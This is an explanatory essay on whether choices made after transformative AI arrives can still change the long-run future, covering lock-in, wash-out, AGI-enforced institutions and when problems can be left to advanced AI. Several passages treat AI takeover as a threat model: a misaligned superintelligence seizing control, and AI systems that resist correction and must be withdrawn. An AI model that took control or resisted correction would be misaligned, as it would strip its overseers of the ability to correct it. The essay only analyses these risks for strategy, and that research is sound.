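# What can still be changed after transformative AI arrives, and how that compares with acting before

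## What it means to act before, during or after the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people expect it within a few decades, some within a few years, and a good number of them believe that only what people do before it arrives will matter. They think that afterwards, either humans will have lost their say over the future or very capable machines will deal with whatever problems remain. Others think large choices will stay open for a while, such as who may use the new systems and who gets what the systems produce. The disagreement affects ordinary decisions, since someone who accepts the first view has no reason to save money for later and little reason to work on anything except AI.

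### The main terms, and where AI stands

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which set out priorities for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI in two ways. The first is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is AI that meets any one of three conditions. AI would count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size. It would also count if it could do, at about the price of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The last condition is that some technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the change. The AI need not resemble a person under either definition. A system that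 could only read papers and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a narrower idea than transformative AI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend.

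Karnofsky had a larger change in mind than people tend to assume. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Muehlhauser adds in a footnote that by 1810 the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may already have been close to inevitable, although most of it still lay ahead. The effect of AI could likewise become close to inevitable before most of it has happened. This report therefore separates at least two dates. The first is arrival, when transformative AI exists and is in use. The second is the end of the transition, the period of rapid change that begins around arrival and lasts until society is stable again. The outcome could become fixed at either date, somewhere in between,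 or not at all.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) offers a usable test for whether a change is "fixed". A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity is one example, since giving it up now would very likely kill a great many people. Lock-in is practical irreversibility in an institution, a value or a division of power. Path-dependence is weaker. It means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices that could have gone otherwise, but people may still be able to change course.

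The transition could be quick if there is an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. In early 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements after the main training run added perhaps another threefold. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI does a very small share of it. Once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's. The paper concludes that a century of technological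 progress would then probably fit into less than a decade.

People would not speed up to match the pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the 20th century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This mismatch is the main reason to treat the transition as a separate period. People could still make consequential decisions during it, but they would have to make them in a hurry, with institutions that move at the old speed.

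By late 2026, AI is capable enough that people argue about whether AGI already exists. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI is less advanced at paid work than at mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The three other models it was compared with scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

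In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Transformative AI in Karnofsky's first sense has not arrived, because nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened yet. But Muehlhauser's remark about 1810 applies here too, since people living through the start of a transition may not be able to tell that it has started.

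### The view that the outcome is all or nothing

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a common view among people who expect superintelligence, which is that the future depends entirely on whether AI is aligned. On this view, if alignment fails, AI permanently takes control from humanity, and if it succeeds, people use AI to solve all their other problems. Human effort would therefore matter little after superintelligence arrives, and only work on alignment would matter before then.

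There are good reasons for the position. Humans will decide questions such as how to divide up space or what rights to give digital beings only if they are still in charge, so it makes sense for anyone who thinks alignment is unsolved and likely to fail to work on alignment first. And if alignment succeeds, it seems wasteful for people to have spent ten years on something that a superintelligence could finish in an afternoon.

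An aligned AI system does what its designers or users intend, whoever they are and whether or not their intentions are good. For example, an aligned AI working for a poultry company would presumably make factory farming cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse list dangers that remain even if alignment succeeds, including a takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence, new weapons, and a scramble for resources beyond Earth. They also argue that some of these problems will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them.

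A little algebra makes the disagreement easier to see. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and colleagues, separates two quantities. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future given that humanity does survive. If a future that fails the first test is worth roughly nothing, then

expected value ≈ Surviving × Flourishing.

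The all-or-nothing view amounts to claiming that Flourishing is already near its maximum, or at least that nobody can do much about it now, so Surviving is the only one worth trying to improve. MacAskill instead puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10% of the best feasible future. At exactly 80% and 10%, their product is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of a quarter, while raising Flourishing from 10% to 20% would double it.

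These numbers are guesses, and they measure only the room for improvement. Flourishing could have far more room for improvement but be much harder to change. In that case, a defender of the all-or-nothing view would be right about what to work on, despite being wrong about what is at stake.

### Aird's question

In February 2021 the researcher Michael Aird raised a related doubt with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, seemed to Aird to assume more than the definition of transformative AI implies. They assumed that an action taken today has value only through its effects before transformative AI arrives and its effects on how people develop and deploy it.

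Aird's example puts the arrival of transformative AI in 2050 and the end of the transition in 2060. If somebody now improves how institutions make decisions, that might prevent a disaster in the 2030s, and it might help governments get through the 2050s. Aird wanted to know whether it could also do some predictable good from 2060 onwards, other than through those two effects.

Aird thought it could, based on history. Countries, religions and political systems that existed before the Industrial Revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. Some people pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the revolution, and their work affected the world that followed. Aird thought people at the time could probably have predicted that those effects would be good. He granted that knowing about the revolution in advance would have been extremely useful to these campaigners, since they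 could have concentrated on the countries that were about to become powerful.

Much of the British campaign against slavery took place during the Industrial Revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. The organised campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s, and Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The abolition example still shows that moral and political effort can outlast an upheaval, but it supports acting during one at least as well as acting beforehand. It is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the campaigns that lasted. Finally, humans stayed in charge throughout the Industrial Revolution, but they may not through the arrival of transformative AI.

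Cotra's answer depended on technology that could lock in values soon after transformative AI arrives. Aird broadly agreed, and thought that more resources should go to possible lock-in events before or around the transition than to other ways of influencing the world after it. But he objected that many people had come to treat a substantial chance of early lock-in as a near certainty, and he suspected that some of them had adopted the simplified conclusion without realizing there was a question to consider.

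Will Aldred, a researcher and a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, later defended the assumption of a break, using nuclear war as the example. If the risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year, independently each year, the chance of at least one conflict before transformative AI arrives is 1 − 0.995ᵀ, where T is the number of years left. That chance is 22% with 50 years left and 7% with 15. So the sooner AI arrives, the less there is to gain from work on nuclear risk, and Aldred thinks the same goes for asteroids, engineered pandemics and other such risks.

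The calculation assumes that arrival is a real cut-off, after which the world is, in Aldred's phrase, a "different ball game". He called this assumption fair and cited a 2019 piece by Muehlhauser, apparently the note on the size of the change. That piece gives the assumption little support, because it explains how big the transition would be, and a very big change can still leave many earlier causes at work, as the Industrial Revolution did. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay that takes animal activists as its main example, goes further than Aldred and argues that there is no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would keep any force once AGI exists. This is a fair challenge to anyone planning around current law, but failing to think of a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. People have also expected clean breaks before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that,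 barring something unforeseeable, nuclear weapons would bring the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century, but none of these happened.

Aird mostly agreed with Aldred. He thought the assumption of a different ball game had a 50% or greater chance of being at least roughly true, but not a 99% chance of being almost entirely true, and he wanted people to take the remaining chance into account when setting priorities.

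The level of confidence in a break matters quite a lot. Suppose it is 50%, the low end, and nuclear risk continues at 0.5% a year if there is no break. If AI arrives in 15 years, the risk that matters over the next 50 years is then about 15%, halfway between 7% (the risk over the first 15 years) and 22% (the risk over all 50). Early arrival therefore cuts the importance of nuclear work by roughly a third, compared with two-thirds in Aldred's version. At 90% confidence in a break, the answer would be close to Aldred's.

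### The time of an action and what it affects

Aldred puts the chance of doom at around 60%, but he also believes that if humanity escapes extinction, important changes of direction still lie ahead, and that it is worth planning for them now. These views are consistent, because when someone acts is separate from which part of the outcome the action changes. People arguing about transformative AI often confuse the two, and so move from "the future after arrival matters" to "wait until after arrival", or from "act now" to "work on alignment".

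The table gives one example for each combination.

| When people act | To affect whether humanity keeps control | To affect how good the future is if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | Develop methods for aligning AI systems | Draft rules for property claims in space |
| During the transition | Limit the authority of AI systems that nobody can yet check | Keep access to the best AI spread among many countries and firms |
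| After the transition | Watch the AI systems that society relies on, and withdraw any that resist correction | Revise an early settlement that turned out to be unfair |

The all-or-nothing view puts nearly all the value in the top left cell. Aird was asking about some of the work in the top right cell, which is done early and has lasting benefits that don't depend on changing how the transition goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want more effort in that cell, though often for a different reason. They expect some of the decisions to come up during the transition, when nobody will have time to prepare. Whether the bottom row contains anything of value depends on how soon lock-in happens and how complete it is.

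Some cases fit more than one column. If a dictator uses an obedient superintelligence to seize the world, most of humanity loses control even though a human still has it. The left column is also narrower than Forethought's Surviving, because an engineered pandemic could end the human future without an AI takeover. Some actions also fit more than one row. A donor who saves money today and spends it during the transition acts both before and during arrival, and saving the money may rule out spending it on things that could be funded only before arrival.

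## Whether choices made after arrival can still change the long-run future

An action taken after arrival could fail to change the long-run future for two opposite reasons. It might come too late, because an earlier event has already locked in the outcome. Or it might come when nothing lasts, so that its effects fade over the centuries until the world looks much as it would have anyway, which is usually called wash-out. An action after arrival can therefore change the long-run future only if the outcome is still open at the time and the world later becomes much more stable.

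### Wash-out

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes two conditions for a lasting effect. Suppose a reformer gives a country an independent judiciary that it would otherwise have lacked. The effect lasts only if the country has a low chance per year of losing its independent judiciary and would have had a low chance per year of gaining one without the reformer. If the judges would have become independent ten years later anyway, the reform made a difference for only those ten years.

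The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for events that cancel a long-term effect. For example, pandemic research might prevent a disaster that would have ended civilisation in 2060. A later catastrophe that ends civilisation anyway would nullify the benefit. The benefit would also be nullified if, without the research, a new civilisation would have risen to replace the lost one.

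If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the share of the original difference that remains after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 0.1% a year, 37% remains after a thousand years and less than 0.005% after ten thousand. Lock-in amounts to a very large fall in r. At a rate of one in a million a year, for example, 99% remains after ten thousand years.

Many people who worry about wash-out make an exception for extinction, which looks permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill questions this exception. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more likely than not that another species eventually builds a civilisation. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are a half, nothing replaces humanity in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction is then worth about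 75% less than if humanity were never replaced, assuming the replacements would be as good as humans.

AI takeover is harder to reconcile with the all-or-nothing view. An AI that took control would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so anyone who opposes takeover for the sake of the far future is already claiming that one kind of civilisation would be predictably worse than another. They then can't easily dismiss the same sort of claim about whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world. They could reasonably reply that human-run futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-run ones, but that is a claim about how much human futures vary rather than about wash-out.

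History is the best evidence for wash-out, since almost nothing in it has lasted. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. The analogy shows only that change can stop. We can expect it to stop because technology could remove most of its causes. So far, rulers have died, failed to choose their successors' values, and built institutions that drifted away from their wishes. Droughts, rebellions, foreign armies and new inventions have upset their plans. Technological maturity, the point at which society has discovered nearly everything it ever will, would end the disruption from new inventions, and advanced AI might help a government deal with the other causes.

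### How closely lock-in technology follows arrival

Replying to Aird, Cotra started from the same thought and suggested that to have a predictable effect for more than several hundred years, people would probably need technology that passes on values much more reliably than anything available today. One example was a space probe with instructions for creating digital life that people would morally value, and error correction to stop the instructions drifting. Transformative AI would greatly speed up research, so this technology might follow soon after. Cotra thought this could explain why many people act as if they can't affect anything after transformative AI arrives.

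Aird objected that early lock-in is not certain, and also pointed out that people can influence a lock-in event after the transition in ways other than changing how the transition goes. For instance, they might build political systems that last long enough to shape that event. Aird thought people had treated "the most compelling reason" to expect lasting influence as "the only reason".

People also tend to take more from Cotra's argument than it supports. Fast lock-in leaves less time for decisions after transformative AI arrives, but it doesn't move those decisions to before arrival. If lock-in technology arrives two years after transformative AI, people will spend those two years deciding how to use it, and those decisions would be some of the most important anyone has ever made.

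The gap depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of one starting within ten years at over one in three. The philosopher Toby Ord finds an explosion credible but thinks AI improving itself probably won't cause one, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If Ord is right, people might use transformative AI for decades before anybody could build Cotra's probe.

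### Institutions that AGI enforces

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the technical case that very stable institutions are possible. They count something as lock-in if, once it happens, some long-run feature of the world is much less uncertain. This definition is broader than practical irreversibility. For example, if the United States became dominant, its government might keep changing forever, yet the far future might still differ predictably from one in which China had won. The definition also covers rulers who could change course at any time but never will. MacAskill thinks the term "lock-in" suggests a trap with no exit, and prefers "persistent path-dependence" for the whole range of cases.

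MacAskill lists six developments that could have such effects. He expects society to race through the relevant technologies in years or decades but doesn't date each one, so the timings here are inferences from what each one needs.

The first is an institution that AGI enforces. Suppose a dominant power wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI enough authority to succeed, perhaps by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in several places. Because the working systems will learn and change, it occasionally reloads an original copy to check that their goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather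 than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

Copying makes enormous lifetimes plausible for stored information. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per year, independently of the others, and that once a year the custodians restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the scheme fails if at least two are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.0003, which is one failure in roughly 3,400 years. With nine copies, it is one failure in roughly 80 million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that AGI-based institutions could competently pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years.

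The arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, but an enemy who found all nine sites, or a flaw shared by every copy, would defeat them all at once. Error correction also preserves mistakes, so a slightly wrong goal in the original AGI would last as long as everything else. The original would also have to rule on situations that nobody imagined when it was trained, and it would presumably need time to learn about them.

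This mechanism fixes a set of rules along with the means of enforcing them. It could begin soon after arrival, provided people can align an AGI well enough to trust it with the job. A single country could do it within its own borders, and the result would last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two rivals could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, but probably later, because each would have to verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its weights reliably enough to do this.

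### Power, territory and minds

A global concentration of power determines who makes the decisions but leaves the decisions themselves open for now. It could come earliest of the six, during an intelligence explosion. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky suggests that whoever is first by a few months could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in science and technology. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

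A dictator might later give up power, or think hard about how to use it. MacAskill is not optimistic, because the people most likely to seize power are also more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. Still, the long-run outcome remains open until the dictator builds institutions to make the regime permanent, though hardly anybody else has a say in it. Donors and campaigners presumably care whether their own later choices can change the future, and the answer may be no even if the dictator's choices can.

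Space settlement could make the division of resources permanent. This mainly assumes that a star system is far easier to defend than to attack, so its first owners can keep it indefinitely. Even if they trade, the final distribution depends heavily on the initial one, whatever rules produced it. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Settlement could therefore start surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, although somebody would first have to build the industry to collect and use that much energy. The assumption about defence is harder to judge, because castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them.

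Very long lives would keep the same people in charge, possibly with the same values. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The imitation could be feasible around the time transformative AI arrives. Uploading a mind or ending biological ageing would take much more research, though AI might complete it quickly. A ruler who expects to live for ever also has a selfish reason to entrench the regime, whereas one who expects to die needs some ideological reason to care what happens afterwards.

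Designing new beings could lock in the values of later generations. With AI this could start at arrival or even before, since developers already try to choose how their systems behave, and most new beings would probably be AI systems. Choosing the preferences of human children would take longer. A dictator who designed the population wouldn't need much surveillance, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop because ordinary people preferred to create beings who agreed with them.

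The last of the six is self-modification, which could let people lock in their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might choose to become certain of a doctrine regardless of the evidence. Someone else might choose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire. The practice could spread well beyond zealots if communities pressured members to make themselves incapable of holding some repugnant view. Digital people could do this first, by editing their own code or weights, while biological people would need much better neuroscience. Self-modification matters for the far future mainly if the people who do it also hold power for a very long time.

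### Lock-in escape velocity

A billion-year regime could be built in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their position for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet for good.

Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. As an invented example, suppose the leaders have a 20% chance of losing power at every stage. After ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years, their chance of still being in power is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If instead the risk halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, their chance of surviving every stage levels off at about 65%. So a regime can start out insecure and still last, provided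 each stage in power makes the next one a good deal safer.

The point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent institutions exists. MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, and gives the US Founding Fathers as a possible example. Their constitution has carried liberal values through more than two centuries in modified form. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions, the Founders will have influenced the far future roughly as they wished. They may even have hoped for such lasting influence. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes John Adams predicting in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years.

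The example supports both sides of the argument about timing. The Founders acted long before anybody could lock anything in, but their success would also depend on what people do after transformative AI arrives. A government that lost the race, or won it and then discarded the constitution, would undo the Founders' influence.

### A model of the open period

A simple model of the time between arrival and lock-in treats lock-in as an event that happens at a constant rate of h per year. The chance that the outcome is still open t years after arrival is then e^(−ht), and the average wait for lock-in is 1/h years. The rates below are illustrative, because nobody can measure the true one.

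| Yearly rate of lock-in | Still open after 2 years | Still open after 5 years | Still open after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 20% | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 50% | 37% | 8% | under 0.01% |

If outcomes close at a continuous rate of 20% a year, about 37% remain open after five years. A single 20% chance of closing at the end of each year would leave 33%. A group that needs five years to organise itself has a decent chance of acting in time at the middle rate, a good chance at the lowest rate and very little chance at the highest.

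Uncertainty about the rate makes late action look better than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose the three rates are equally likely. Using their average, 25% a year, gives a 0.7% chance that the outcome is still open after 20 years. Averaging the three probabilities in the last column instead gives 13%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is low. Aird's complaint about overconfidence in early lock-in therefore matters a lot for plans that would take decades.

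A constant rate is too simple, because lock-in might be unlikely for the first few years and then very likely once a particular technology works. Different things could also become fixed at different times. For example, military power could be settled in year two while ownership of the stars is still undecided in year thirty. The rate may never fall to zero because, as Karnofsky argues, a society that declines to lock itself in can still choose to do so later, and a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

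The table also doesn't measure how much influence remains. In the model, every lock-in happens after arrival, even at 50% a year, so somebody who is ready in the first few months could still influence most of them. A low lock-in rate also has a drawback. If lock-in never happens, people can act at any time, but at the 0.1% rate of nullifying events used earlier, what they achieve lasts about a thousand years on average, which falls short of the effects MacAskill has in mind.

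### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in is anything like as likely as MacAskill suggests. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can live more or less for ever, and their values often change greatly. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete with each other constantly. Hanson thinks MacAskill's fear needs a single AI or organisation to shoot far ahead of everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely. Even then, it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. (This last point seems to me-too-late for most purposes, given that a billion years under one regime would be quite enough lock-in to worry about.)

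Hanson also questions whether large institutions can avoid decay. *Will World Government Rot?* compares global governance to software, which tends to get worse with age. As developers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its parts become more dependent on one another, until changes are so expensive that the owners replace it. Legal codes become similarly tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. The post leaves open whether a world government would also decay.

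But Hanson attributes software decay to the need to keep adapting. At technological maturity there would be much less to adapt to, and an institution could restore its original design whenever it drifted. Decay is a much bigger problem before then, because an institution founded just after arrival would have to survive what may be the fastest change in history. Decay is therefore a stronger objection to lock-in during the transition than afterwards, and it gives some reason to expect the open period to last longer than the technology alone would suggest.

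Karnofsky accepts that technology seems less likely to remove competition, in the form of attack from outside, than any other source of change. This threat might still disappear if one power wins, if the major powers divide up the galaxy and keep to the agreement, or if defence turns out to be much easier than attack. Karnofsky is far from confident that any of these will happen.

However, continued competition wouldn't necessarily leave the future open to choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding it was a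 good idea. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves could go through a similar process much faster, and those that cared about anything besides work and reproduction might lose out.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, such a future is at least as likely as all three being absent. If each has a 50% chance of appearing when the ones before it have not, the chance that none appears is 12.5%. For that to fall below 1%, each 50% chance would have to be nearly 80%.

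But a world government able to restrain competition could also lock in its own values. Hanson thinks this is the greater danger, and that values will converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. MacAskill's 2022 book acknowledged a version of this problem when it said that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Neither has shown which danger is larger. Still, the choice between central regulation and competition matters a great deal, and it could well still be open after arrival. Karnofsky argues similarly about a world that stays free and unpredictable. If lock-in or unrestrained competition could have happened instead, then whoever prevented them had an enormous influence on the long-run future, even without determining anything else about it.

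### Lasting effects and good effects

Other critics accept that some effects will last but deny that anyone can predict which will be good. Life extension might keep a tyrant in power for a million years, but it might also give rulers time to learn from their mistakes, which they rarely have now. Someone who hastens or delays life extension for the sake of the far future needs to know which outcome is more likely.

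The objection exposes a gap in MacAskill's case. The essay sets three conditions for an effect to count: history could easily have gone otherwise, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes the expected value of the future. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. But this is an estimate of how much will be settled, and it doesn't show which actions would make the future better. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one worth 0 and the other 100. Once events settle which one occurs, all the variance is gone. Someone who raises the chance of the better future from 50% to 51% adds 1 to the expected value of 50, but someone with the same power who can't tell the two futures apart adds nothing to it.

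Tarsney treats these as two separate challenges. The control challenge is that even a perfectly informed person would lack the power to make a large and lasting difference. The epistemic challenge is that useful actions exist but people can't tell them from useless or harmful ones. Most of the mechanisms above address the control challenge better than the epistemic one.

One reply is that people don't need to predict the far future in any detail. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains that many longtermist proposals aim at attractor states, conditions that society tends to stay in once it enters them. Society could enter some of these soon, so people mainly need to forecast the next few decades and judge which state is better. This reply works well when the comparison is easy, as with permanent rule by a sadist, which is worse than almost any alternative. It works much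 less well for choosing between two decent constitutions, or for deciding how cautious a society should be about letting people edit their own beliefs.

People acting after arrival should find some of these judgements easier, because they will know which countries and companies are ahead, what the AI systems are like, and whether defence beats attack. That is one reason for the common view that lasting agreements should wait, although Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while the parties are still uncertain. People may also have less control after arrival. If power becomes concentrated during the transition, most of them will be unable to act on what they have learned.

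## Which problems can be left for advanced AI to solve

If people will know more after arrival and have far better tools, it is tempting to leave most problems until then. The argument for doing so builds on the all-or-nothing view, and MacAskill and Moorhouse state it before they criticise it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Problems other than alignment will arise only after superintelligence exists.
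2. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take control, and earlier work on the other problems will have been pointless.
3. If it is aligned, people will use it to solve those problems at least as well as they could have by starting now.
4. Therefore people should work on alignment now and leave everything else.

The conclusion follows from the premises only because of the words "at least as well". A superintelligence might solve a problem and still leave people worse off than if they had started working on it earlier. For example, it might begin advising on who should own the asteroids after one company has already taken them.

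### Why drug discovery can wait

The argument works well for drug discovery, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept. Suppose a team of chemists tests 1,000 candidate drugs a year for ten years, and then an AI system arrives that can test a million a year. The AI could repeat the team's ten years of work in under four days, so that work brings later discoveries forward by less than four days. It may still greatly help people who fall ill before the AI arrives.

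Drug discovery has three features that other problems lack: a molecule can still be found later, nearly everyone wants the search to succeed, and a trial can show whether a drug works.

Even in medicine, some work can't wait for advanced AI. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), avturchin pointed out that research on ageing consists largely of collecting data about very slow processes. However capable an AI is in 2035, it can't analyse blood samples from 2027 unless someone took them that year.

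### When waiting fails

Some problems will arrive before AI that can deal with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can help anyone govern that disruption. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Superintelligence would not fix this later, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than AI takeover, because an AI-driven coup is easier with the help of willing humans who already have some power.

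People can sometimes change the order of events. Even a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System would give society time to get superintelligent advice before settlement begins. Leaving a problem for advanced AI may therefore require some early work.

Other problems arrive late, after people have already set precedents for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Current norms could affect how many drones countries build later. After more than ten years of talks, countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on these weapons. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'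 pact*. A group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one. But the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the convention hosting the talks works by consensus, so any member can block a deal.

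The UN decision supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of how long treaties take. It gives less reason for optimism about what early work achieves, because campaigners who started a decade ago have still not secured a rule. Armies may also set a precedent before any rule is agreed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflicts.

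Space is a less certain example. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A year later, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* still called this an unusually influential time, mainly because SpaceX has cut the cost of launches. But it expressed doubt that space governance matters yet, since space may become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion.

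Deferring a problem can also fail because some necessary steps take years and AI can't speed them up much. Governments need time to negotiate and build institutions, and officials need time to learn the background to decisions they will face. Political terms usually last years too, so early action can affect who holds office when superintelligence arrives.

The example about terms of office depends heavily on when AI arrives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord applies a forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo to US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later terms. In November Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. If so, it will begin before the next US presidential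 election and before the UN's experts are due to finish. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, three presidential elections from now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two more reasons to start early. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, and early work can change when AI help becomes available and who gets it.

### A test for deferral

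These conditions can be turned into questions to ask in order:

1. Could the problem do serious or lasting damage before AI can help with it?
2. Will a good way of dealing with it disappear before then?
3. Does some necessary step take years, even with AI's help?
4. Might the people in charge lack good AI advice, or ignore it?
5. If the answer to any of these is yes, is there something people can do now that would probably help?

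If the answer to all four questions is no, the problem can wait. The questions work best when applied to each part of a problem separately, because in many problems only some parts can wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions cover the first four questions. The last is needed because an urgent problem can still be hopeless. Michael Dickens, in a review of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, considered digital minds, moral error, the misuse of AI and several similar issues, and saw "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI. Dickens argues that if transformative AI can help with these problems, working on them now has little benefit, and if it can't, perhaps because values get locked in first, people have little hope of solving them in time.

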